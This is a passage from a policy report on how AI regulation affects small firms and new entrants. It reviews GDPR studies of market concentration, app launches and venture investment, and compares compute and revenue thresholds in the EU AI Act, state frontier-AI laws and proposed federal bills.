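Standards and shared templates could do more, because they let firms share a cost that each would otherwise pay alone. A standard spares each company the work of deciding what "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently representative" data means. Participants in Renda and colleagues' workshops also suggested platforms where small firms would share testing facilities and quality systems, and some mentioned that Singapore subsidises testing. But standards also have drawbacks. The OECD's *Making digital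 regulation work* (2025) describes significant yearly expenses for following them and unequal influence in the committees that write them. It also found that companies would have about six months to apply the standards but needed at least twelve, a problem the postponement was partly meant to solve.

Regulatory sandboxes let a company develop or test a system under a regulator's supervision and get legal advice before launch. They suit a start-up with one unusual product better than a template does, but they take so much staff time that a regulator can admit only a few firms at once. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) proposed an EU-level sandbox from 2028, after the first high-risk duties have begun. Officials planned only three full-time staff to run it, so national sandboxes will have to take most of the firms.

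The Commission did not estimate what sandboxes save. It wrote that, apart from the few measures it costed, there was "no reliable evidence" from which to calculate the effect of its simplifications. That description fits the relief as a whole, because the duties it is supposed to lighten have not started.

Lower fines reduce the cost of breaking the rules but leave the cost of following them unchanged. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the ceiling is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A firm with a turnover of 2 million euros therefore risks a fine of at most 60,000 euros, less than one year of compliance costs in the hiring example. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes high costs as a reason for firms to avoid as much of the Act as they can, and heavy penalties as a reason to keep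 to its letter. The smallest firms face relatively high costs and low fines, so the threat of having to withdraw the product has to be the main deterrent.

Automation may eventually cut compliance costs by more than any of these measures. The 2021 estimates consist largely of hours of human work, much of it reading, writing and checking records. Marino and Lane propose, as a design for future research, software that would continuously inspect an AI system, report where it breaks the rules and repair the fault. They expect this to lower a barrier to entering markets. The tools available now are simpler "compliance checkers", online questionnaires that tell a company which duties apply to it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) collected 48 reports from such tools to compare them with the text of the Act. A reliable checker would save a start-up some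 of the spending on legal advice that the 2021 study left out of its figures, but the start-up would still have to do the testing and run the quality system.

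## What did the GDPR do to small firms and competition?

Economists have had more than eight years to measure the effects of the GDPR, whereas the EU AI Act's high-risk duties have yet to begin. We can learn from the GDPR how a broad digital law affects firms of different sizes, but not how exempting activities that began before a certain date affects them, because the law has no lasting exemption of that kind. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018, and recital 171 gave companies those two years to bring their existing data processing into line. From then on, a retailer with a customer database from 1998 had the same duties as a new retailer.

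The law also makes few allowances for size. According to Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, it affects more than 20 million firms and sets no minimum firm size. Firms must keep personal data secure, report breaches, and let people see, correct or delete their data. Many must also appoint a data protection officer. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A firm with yearly revenue of 2 million euros can therefore be fined up to ten times that amount, far more than the AI Act allows for small firms.

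The GDPR's effects are hard to measure because almost no comparable firms were unaffected. The law covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and it took effect everywhere on the same day. Researchers have either compared the same firms before and after, which attributes the effects of anything else that happened in 2018 to the law, or compared European firms with American ones, some of which also changed their behaviour.

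### Websites and their suppliers

A news website usually relies on other companies to sell its advertising space, count its visitors and host its videos, and many of these suppliers receive data about the visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2020) recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used. They loaded each site once in the two days before GDPR enforcement began and 13 more times by early December 2018, through a connection that made their computer appear to be in France.

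Within a week of enforcement, the average site had gone from 14.5 suppliers to 12.4, a fall of 15%. Advertising suppliers fell by 24%. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became more concentrated. The researchers measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

On the concentration index, four firms with 25% each score 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The index for all suppliers together rose from 146 to 171, or 17%. These values are low because the calculation puts every kind of supplier into one market and counts Google's services separately. In visitor measurement, where Google Analytics dominates, the index rose from 4,116 to 4,355. American regulators look more closely at mergers that add about 100 points.

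Among websites that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival before the GDPR and dropped one of them afterwards, 98.9% kept Google. Google and Facebook still lost customers. The proportion of sites using Google's advertising platform fell from 62.8% to 57.2%, and the proportion using Facebook's fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. The two companies' market shares rose only because other suppliers lost more.

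Most of these changes were gone by the end of 2018, when the average number of suppliers and the overall index were back at their earlier levels. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), reports that the effect persisted only in advertising. According to the 2020 paper, sites still used 6% fewer advertising suppliers in December, and the index for advertising was 6% higher.

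Although the totals recovered, suppliers usually did not win back the customers they had lost in May. By the end of the year, websites had restored only a third of the ties they cut in the first week, and most of the growth came from websites signing up with suppliers they had not used before.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found a much smaller gain for Google.

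| | Johnson and colleagues | Peukert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | About 27,000 popular sites | About 110,000, including many less popular ones |
| Apparent location of the visitor | France | California |
| Comparison | Two days before with one week after | 12 months before with 6 months after |
| Google's market share before | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Change in Google's share | +3.1 points | +0.3 points |
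| Rise in the concentration index | 17% | 1.7% |

Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from timing. Johnson and colleagues measured the market in the week when firms were most nervous, while Peukert and colleagues estimated the change over six months, after allowing for existing trends. The visitor's location also matters because some websites changed less for Americans than for Europeans. Together the studies suggest a large shock that faded quickly and a small lasting gain for Google, the biggest supplier. Google's gain was larger in visitor measurement, where its share rose by 1.4 points from 39.4%, but it lost 1.1 points in video players.

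Peukert and colleagues found that the thousand most popular websites cut their suppliers by less than other sites did. Even sites outside Europe with no European audience cut back, at least for a while, although the GDPR didn't apply to them. Comparisons that use such sites as an unaffected group will therefore understate the law's effects.

### Did a third of apps disappear?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove about a third of available apps out of the store and cut the launch of new ones by 47%. Using a model of how people choose apps, it estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually be 32% lower.

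Exits and launches need separate treatment because a developer knows what an existing app earns but can only guess what a new one will earn. Suppose an app earns 2,000 euros and making it comply would cost 3,000. Its developer withdraws it, and consumers lose little. Now suppose ten developers each plan a new app that costs 10,000 euros to build. Nine of the apps will earn 2,000 and one will earn 150,000, but nobody knows which. The average is 16,800, so all ten launch. If compliance raises the cost of each app to 18,000, none of them launches, including the one that would have earned 150,000.

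The data on app launches fit this account. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as total launches, and NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* estimates that the number of successful new apps fell by over 40%.

The data on exits are much weaker. Kollnig and Binns (2022), two computer scientists at the University of Oxford, pointed out in *Response* that Google began removing outdated apps from its store in 2018 on a larger scale than ever before, having announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March, another half a million by the end of April, and a further 750,000 between mid-May and October. By these figures, about 45% of the decline came before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues' model implies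 that weak apps leave when the law takes effect and not before, so the early losses fit Google's removals better than a response to the GDPR.

Apple's store is a useful comparison because the GDPR also applied there. It had no similar collapse, although its number of apps kept falling, as it had since 2016. Apple had always removed old apps, so it had no backlog to clear.

In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers who were still in the market. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey may understate the losses because it left out developers who had quit. Even so, one developer in seven removing an app is far below the estimate that the law removed a third of all apps. The estimate for launches is more credible, because Google's purge of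 clones and abandoned apps doesn't easily explain why so many fewer new apps became popular. Google's stricter review of new apps and its 2018 changes to search results may explain part of that drop.

### Investment in start-ups

Start-ups depend on outside money more than established firms do, so a law that deters investors hurts them most. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, European start-ups closed fewer deals and raised less money relative to those elsewhere. The effect was strongest for newer firms, firms that work with data, and firms that sell to consumers. The law's adoption in 2016 had much less effect.

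AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* puts the fall in investment at 36% relative to start-ups elsewhere, but a relative figure can overstate Europe's loss. If Europe and America each start with 100 deals and ten move from Europe to America, Europe loses 10% of its deals, but its relative fall is 18%, from 100 deals per 100 American ones to 90 per 110. Jia and her co-authors acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the lost investment had gone to American firms, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. Investment outside Europe did rise slightly over the period, according to IAPP's *Academic report*. The same report says investment in European start-ups that focus on privacy and security rose by 50%, so the law also created a market for some entrants.

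A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), used data from 2014 to 2019. It found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018 and put in less money. Again, the decline was largest for newer and data-related firms. American investors turned towards firms closer to home. When they did invest in Europe, they more often joined a group led by a European investor, which offset part of the decline. The data end before the pandemic, so it doesn't distort the comparison, but the study can't show whether American investors returned once they understood the law better.

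### Costs by firm size

The broadest study, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2026), covers ordinary firms as well as technology companies. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with American firms in the same industry that had used similar amounts of cloud services before the law. It excludes multinationals to keep the two groups separate. Two years after enforcement began, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American firms and used 15% less computing power.

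The researchers then worked out how much more expensive data must have become to produce such a change. They first estimated how easily firms swap data for computation when prices change, and found that they hardly do. In their model, the ratio of computation C to data D depends on the prices p_c and p_d as follows:

log(C/D) = constant + σ × log[(1 + λ) × p_d / p_c]

Here λ is the extra cost that the law adds to each unit of data, and σ measures how easily firms substitute computation for data. Before the law, σ was between 0.32 and 0.44, depending on the industry. With a σ of 0.4, a 22% rise in the cost of data raises the ratio of computation to data by only about 8%, so a modest shift in the ratio implies a large rise in the cost of data.

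The estimated rise in the cost of data averaged 22%. It was 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. The effect on total costs was small because data is a minor expense for most firms. Variable production costs, which rise with output, went up by 0.6% in software, 0.2% in other services and 0.1% in manufacturing. These increases are far smaller than the burden on the small hiring-software company in the compliance cost example, because the GDPR estimates leave out fixed costs.

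It is surprising that small firms paid about twice as much extra per unit of data as large firms, because a cost that rises in proportion to the amount of data should give large firms no advantage. A small firm may spend an hour handling a request to delete data, while a large firm has software for it. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers inferred the costs from how firms behaved and did not observe what they spent the money on. They also saw only one cloud provider's records, though they got similar results when they excluded firms that used several providers.

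Profits also reflect fixed costs. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, 2024) compares firms by how much they sold to people covered by the law. The working-paper version reports that exposed firms' profits fell by 8% and their sales by 2%. Profits at small technology companies fell by nearly twice the average percentage, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. We would expect this pattern if much of the cost was fixed.

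Companies' own estimates of what they spent are less useful. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys in which compliance cost $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for the largest. Many small firms don't earn $1.7 million a year, so that figure can't be typical for a small firm.

### Why larger firms did better

Fixed costs explain why some small firms earned less or never launched. They don't explain why websites dropped small suppliers, since a website pays nothing towards a supplier's compliance. Johnson and colleagues modelled the website's decision instead. A website's expected profit after the law is

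(1 − φ − 0.04α) × R − p × q

where R is its revenue, φ the share of revenue that it spends on the goods it sells, α the chance it sees of being fined, and p × q what it pays its suppliers. The 0.04 is the maximum fine of 4% of revenue, so the risk works like a tax.

Suppose a news site sells no goods, so φ is zero. A small advertising network brings it 1,000 euros and charges 970, leaving the site 30. If the site is sure it will be fined, the network's contribution falls by 40 euros and the site loses 10 by keeping it. If the site puts the chance of a fine at one half, it still expects to gain 10. Google's platform, which might bring in 50,000 euros and charge 30,000, is worth keeping in both cases. In this example, the site drops small suppliers because it gained little from them to begin with, even if they handle data as carefully as Google does.

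Websites may also think that a big supplier is legally safer. Under the GDPR, a website can be jointly responsible for what its suppliers do with visitors' data. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice held that an online clothing retailer shared responsibility with Facebook for the data collected by a "Like" button on its pages. Peukert and colleagues argue that a website reduces its own risk by choosing a supplier with the resources to survive a legal challenge. Large suppliers also do more of the work in-house, and passing data between departments is less risky than passing it between firms. Neither study can separate this motive from the simpler explanation that Google's services were better, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge.

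Economists expected consent to be the most important explanation, because people click "accept" more readily for a company they know, and a company with many services can ask once for all of them. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing websites that had installed a standard consent tool with those that had not. Concentration rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, 17.8% in the first and 16.8% in the second. However, only 7% of the websites had such a tool, and few websites in 2018 showed visitors a list of suppliers. The result shows that consent didn't cause the jump in May 2018, but it leaves open whether Google has gained from easier consent since.

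GDPR enforcement was weak in the first two years, when regulators criticised the advertising industry but imposed no fine large enough to set a precedent. Most of the large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so cases against them depend heavily on one regulator. In a 2020 survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 21 of the 30 national authorities said they had too little money, staff or technical capacity. Large fines came later, including 1.2 billion euros for Meta in May 2023. Of the 1,730 public fines that Demirer and colleagues collected, a quarter were below 2,000 euros, and one restaurant paid 75 euros.

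Weak enforcement let the giants keep practices that regulators thought unlawful, but it also helped their small rivals. Among websites with mostly European visitors, those in countries with lenient regulators, such as Bulgaria and Greece, were back to their old number of suppliers by July 2018, while those in countries with strict regulators, such as Germany and Sweden, took until the end of the year. If every website had continued to fear a fine, small suppliers might have lost customers for longer. No study shows what would have happened if regulators had fined Google heavily in 2018 and left small suppliers alone.

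### What the studies leave out

Johnson and colleagues stopped after 27 weeks and Peukert and colleagues after six months, so both studies would miss a small firm that failed in 2020 and a rival that replaced it in 2021. Demirer and colleagues followed firms for nearly two years after enforcement and found that the cut in data storage persisted, which suggests that the quick rebound among websites isn't typical of the whole economy.

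Much of the evidence also comes from online advertising, which the law was partly meant to shrink. A firm that sells cross-website tracking should lose revenue under a privacy law, and some of the apps that left had probably misused personal data. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the law, though this partly continued an earlier trend. Google's purge removed apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, and many others were copies of popular apps with trackers added. Counting such apps as lost innovation makes the law look worse than it was. Small firms can misuse data as badly as large ones, so a fall in their number is not necessarily harmful.

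The studies measure the GDPR's costs far better than its benefits. The 32% loss to consumers that Janßen and colleagues estimate covers the use of apps and assigns no value to privacy. Demirer and colleagues estimate that production costs rose by 18.1 billion euros a year across the industries they studied, and they also leave out the benefits. That is about 40 euros a year for each of the EU's nearly 450 million inhabitants, and including fixed costs would raise the figure. None of this research shows whether people value the law's protection at more than that.

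### What carries over to AI rules

The finding about business customers' behaviour is the one most likely to apply to AI. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system has duties as a deployer under the EU AI Act, and it depends on its supplier for the documents and instructions it needs to meet them. A cautious bank may therefore prefer a supplier that it expects to still be in business in five years. Any shift towards large suppliers should be slower than it was among websites. A news site used a dozen suppliers at once and could drop one in an afternoon, whereas an employer usually has one hiring tool and reconsiders it when the contract ends. The shift would appear over several years of purchases, so researchers would find it harder to attribute to the law.

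Expectations about enforcement should matter for AI regulation too. Websites reacted within days of the start of GDPR enforcement, before any regulator had fined anyone, and relaxed when no fines came. If buyers of AI behave the same way, the largest shift away from small suppliers may come around December 2027, before anyone knows how strictly regulators will interpret the rules. The AI Act's lower ceiling on fines for small firms reduces the risk to small suppliers, but it does little for a large customer worried about its own fine.

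Consent, however, has little relevance to the AI Act, because the Act's high-risk duties do not depend on it. The estimates for data storage don't apply either. Nearly every firm holds personal data, but far fewer sell or use high-risk AI, and those that do will pay much more.

The GDPR studies also don't measure the effect of exempting older systems, because the GDPR applied to existing apps too. Their developers had to pay for compliance or withdraw them, and so faced some of the same costs as newcomers. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, the seller of an existing hiring tool can keep it on the market without doing anything to comply. Only new launches bear the cost, and the app study's evidence of harm is strongest for launches. The GDPR studies therefore probably understate the advantage of established firms where the exemption applies.

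The GDPR binds firms of every size, while the strictest AI duties for general-purpose models apply only above a threshold. A small developer below that threshold has few of the fixed costs that seem to have hurt small firms after 2018. But its customers may still require the same safety documents from every supplier, whether or not the law does.

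## Do size thresholds protect new and small developers?

Legislators have reserved most of the costly duties on general-purpose AI for the largest developers, which they identify by the amount of computation used to train a model, the company's revenue, or both.

The EU bases its threshold on training computation and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is unusually capable or widely used. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

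California, New York and Illinois set their compute threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and add a revenue test. A company that trains a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must meet many more requirements. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three laws. The table is based on another comparison, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

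| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Register with the state | No | New York and Illinois |
| Pay for a yearly outside audit | No | Illinois, from 2028 |

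Lawyers disagree about which models New York's law covers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it covers only models whose computation cost more than $100 million, whereas Latham & Watkins finds the three definitions materially identical. Latham & Watkins is probably right about the current text, because the $100 million test was in the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, and legislators agreed to bring that bill closer to California's law before the governor signed it that December.

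### What smaller frontier developers owe

A smaller frontier developer's report has to give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a contact address. Most companies already put nearly all of this on a product page. The duty to report incidents is more demanding. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours and California allows 15 days, but all three allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The company therefore needs someone who watches for incidents and knows where to report them.

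Smaller companies that skip their reports may damage their reputations, but they face little risk of state penalties. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law's fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, as applying to large frontier developers. California's fines also apply to large developers.

California's law requires a report when a developer releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. Models that were on sale before the law took effect in January 2026 are therefore exempt unless the developer substantially modifies them. The exemption gives incumbents little advantage, because the report takes little work and developers replace their models often. A large developer's safety framework must also cover its older frontier models.

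### How many models are above the lines?

Nobody knows exactly how many models exceed the thresholds, because developers rarely publish how much computation they used. The research group Epoch AI estimates it from chips, training time and other clues. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold. Only a few had passed 10²⁶ operations, and xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was among the first. There are far fewer companies than models, because the leading developers have each trained several.

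In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They also expected the number of models added each year to grow. A fixed threshold that covers only a handful of companies when it is enacted will soon cover more.

### A start-up crosses 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a start-up with $120 million in annual revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Assume each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is plausible for recent hardware, and rents for $3 an hour. The run takes about 33 million chip-hours and costs $100 million. With 12,000 chips, it lasts about four months.

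The start-up counts as a smaller frontier developer in the three states. If two employees at $250,000 each write the reports and handle incidents, compliance costs $500,000 a year, or 0.4% of revenue. That is a small expense for a company that has just spent $100 million on one training run.

In the EU, the developer would have to meet all the obligations for models with systemic risk, because its model is at twelve times the threshold and the presumption of systemic risk has no exception for low revenue. The 20 testing and safety staff in the earlier cost example would cost about 3% of its revenue, several times what it would spend complying with the state laws.

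The European threshold is also within reach of companies with far less money. At the same prices, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $8 million, which many start-ups can raise. That figure excludes salaries and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run.

### Would a company stay small to avoid the rules?

Economists have found firms bunching just below size thresholds in other areas of regulation. Many French labour laws apply once a company has 50 employees, and France has far more companies with 49 employees than with 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Some of the bunching may be due to misreporting, as Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) concluded that many French firms under-reported their staff.

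American accounting law is a closer parallel to Illinois's audits. After the Enron scandal, Congress required listed companies to have their financial controls checked, but regulators repeatedly delayed this for companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies stayed under the limit by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders.

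The start-up would face a similar choice when its revenue reached $500 million. Suppose the full programme for large developers costs $10 million a year, or $9.5 million more than it pays now. If it keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it needs another $32 million in sales to cover the difference. It would be better off with revenue of $499 million than with anything between $500 million and $532 million.

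A company that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range in about a month, so it has little reason to turn customers away to avoid it. A company growing 5% a year takes 15 months, which is long enough to tempt its managers to hold revenue down. But few companies that train frontier models grow so slowly, so the revenue threshold probably distorts behavior much less than the French threshold did.

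Computation is easier to keep below a threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP can avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties by using a tenth less, and the model will be only slightly worse. The state thresholds give developers little reason to do this, because a small developer has so few duties just above them. Regulators also rely on developers' own calculations, and the French experience suggests that they should check them.

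Developers incur some compliance costs before they reach the threshold. Latham & Watkins advises companies approaching frontier scale to build their compliance systems well in advance. In Illinois, a developer that first qualifies as large after 2028 has 90 days to hire an auditor, who must understand frontier AI safety and have no financial interest in the company. Few people will meet both conditions at first, so a newly large developer could have as much trouble finding an auditor as small makers of medical devices had finding a certifier.

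### How fixed lines go wrong

A fixed compute threshold covers more new developers as computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that costs $83 million today would cost $38 million in three years. Each year, a threshold meant for the largest companies will cover smaller and poorer ones.

Better training methods let capable models stay below compute thresholds. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 23 over three years. A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would need 4.4 × 10²⁴ at the end, less than half the European threshold.

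In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an early example of a model that fell well under the European threshold but performed close to models above it. Epoch AI estimated that its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a much stronger reasoner built from V3 with comparatively little extra training. A model can also perform better if its user lets it work longer on each question, and that computation does not count towards the thresholds.

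A fixed threshold therefore comes to cover companies that pose little danger and to miss some that pose a lot. The first mistake burdens entrants more, and the revenue test corrects most of it in the three states. But the test makes the second mistake worse, because it also protects rich companies that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without putting a product on sale. If such a company trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and kept it in-house, the states would not require it to publish a framework or undergo an audit, and it would not need to produce a model report until it released the model. It would have to report serious incidents but would have few other obligations.

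The affiliate rule can push a small developer over the threshold. Because revenue includes companies under common control, a start-up with $30 million in sales becomes a large developer as soon as a big technology group buys it. This prevents a large company from avoiding the duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. An investor's revenue does not count if the investor lacks control, so two start-ups with the same model and the same wealthy backer can have different duties if the backer owns 40% of one and all of the other.

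### Building on someone else's model

Most new AI companies never train a large model from scratch. They adapt an existing one, often by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. A start-up that adapts a very large model might worry about becoming responsible for the whole model.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a start-up would have to use more than 10²⁵ to become a provider, and fine-tuning for a legal or medical product typically takes thousands of times less. A start-up that crossed that line would be the provider of a model with systemic risk and owe the full set of duties. Someone who adapts a smaller model past the one-third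 mark has only the basic duties, and only for the changes.

If the start-up does not know how much computation the original model took, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²², a hundred times lower, for other general-purpose models. A company that builds on a small model of unknown origin could therefore become a provider fairly easily.

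The one-third allowance is generous to start-ups, and perhaps too generous for safety, since R1 showed how much a modest amount of extra training can add. But it at least gives small companies a clearer answer than the American definitions, which count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars, a literal reader could add the two and call the start-up a frontier developer. Legislators almost certainly did not intend that, and a court would probably look at who did the original training. A short exclusion for small modifications would remove the ambiguity.

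### Whom would the bills in Congress cover?

The clearest federal thresholds are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill counts spending on AI as well as revenue, and measures both over the previous 36 months:

- Any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP is a frontier developer. It owes transparency and incident reports, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains.
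- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A verifier with a federal licence would assess whether its precautions are adequate.

Companies under common control count together here too. The next table applies the rules to five imaginary companies, each with a new model above 10²⁶ FLOP on sale in Europe and America.

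| Company | Revenue last year | AI spending over three years | Three states | July FRONTIER Act | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up | $120 million | $600 million | Smaller | Lowest tier | Full duties |
| Laboratory with its first product | $5 million | $3 billion | Smaller | Lowest tier | Full duties |
| Well-funded challenger | $300 million | $4 billion | Smaller | Large | Full duties |
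| Software group with one big model | $8 billion | $900 million | Large | Lowest tier | Full duties |
| Leading developer | $20 billion | $40 billion | Large | Very large | Full duties |

The FRONTIER Act comes closer than the state laws to identifying the companies that build frontier AI. It would spare the software group, for which AI is a sideline, and bind the challenger that has spent $4 billion. Its weakness is that a company must meet both tests. The laboratory in the second row has spent $3 billion but stays in the lowest tier because it earns almost nothing. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and leaves start-ups alone, according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. That is a fair description of the audit requirement, but the lightest duties would reach a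 start-up that trained a large enough model.

Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte, and its thresholds may differ from July's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the July bill would have displaced some of them. Under any of the three, a company in the lowest federal tier would still have to meet state requirements, and the software group in the table would be no better off.

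Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The effect on entrants would depend heavily on where Congress set the threshold, because a delay hurts a newcomer more than an incumbent. A company waiting for approval of its first model has nothing to sell, while an established rival can keep selling its previous one. Protecting capable small companies would require either a higher threshold or a firm deadline for the regulator.

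The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes rules for "frontier labs" but gives no computation or revenue threshold. Under the draft, government evaluators would test models inside the companies, which might cost a small developer less than hiring auditors.

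The draft could also favour incumbents by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. A challenger has to improve faster than the leader to catch up, so giving every company the same limit would fix their ranking on the day the limit began. The regulator could avoid this by applying limits only to companies at or near the frontier. There is a good safety argument for this, because a company that is catching up builds models whose dangers others have already encountered.

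### Better thresholds

One proposal is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, so that it rises with the frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number above fixed thresholds would rise steadily. A relative threshold would suit entrants well. If the largest run were 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁶ and the start-up would be exempt.

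A model doesn't become safer when somebody trains a bigger one. A model that can help make a biological weapon in 2027 can still do so in 2029, when an indexed threshold may have risen above it. Indexing makes sense for duties meant to uncover new dangers, such as reporting on untested capabilities, but much less sense for duties to guard against known ones.

A threshold based on capability would target dangerous abilities directly. The EU's legal definition already does this in principle, using computation as a proxy. But a developer can't know whether it is covered until it has tested the model, and testing is the fixed cost that small companies most need to avoid. Developers would also have a reason to run weak tests. A workable compromise is to use computation to decide whose models must take a short standard test, preferably one the government pays for. The heavy duties would then apply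 only to developers whose models show dangerous abilities.

A threshold could also be based on spending. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed regulating companies according to what they spend on AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as a possible trigger. A small company can't cross that threshold by accident or because chips get cheaper. Used alone, a spending threshold would also cover a laboratory that spends billions but has no customers. It would miss a company that built something dangerous cheaply, so a capability test would still be needed.

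Someone has to be able to change whichever measure legislators choose. Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes laws that pair a broad definition by Congress with a detailed one that an agency can update. The European Commission can update the EU threshold. The July FRONTIER Act would have the regulator review its thresholds at least every two years, but allow it only to raise them. Small companies would therefore be protected from being brought under the law later by a lower threshold. But if better methods made a run of 10²⁵ FLOP as dangerous as today's largest runs, the regulator would need Congress to lower the threshold.

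From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should change the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. New York and Illinois copied California's thresholds, so they may well adopt any changes California makes to them.

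## Are developers of open models burdened more than closed ones?

The size thresholds for general-purpose models apply to both open and closed developers, but other rules affect them differently.

### What the EU exempts

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open developers don't have to write either set of documentation or appoint a representative.

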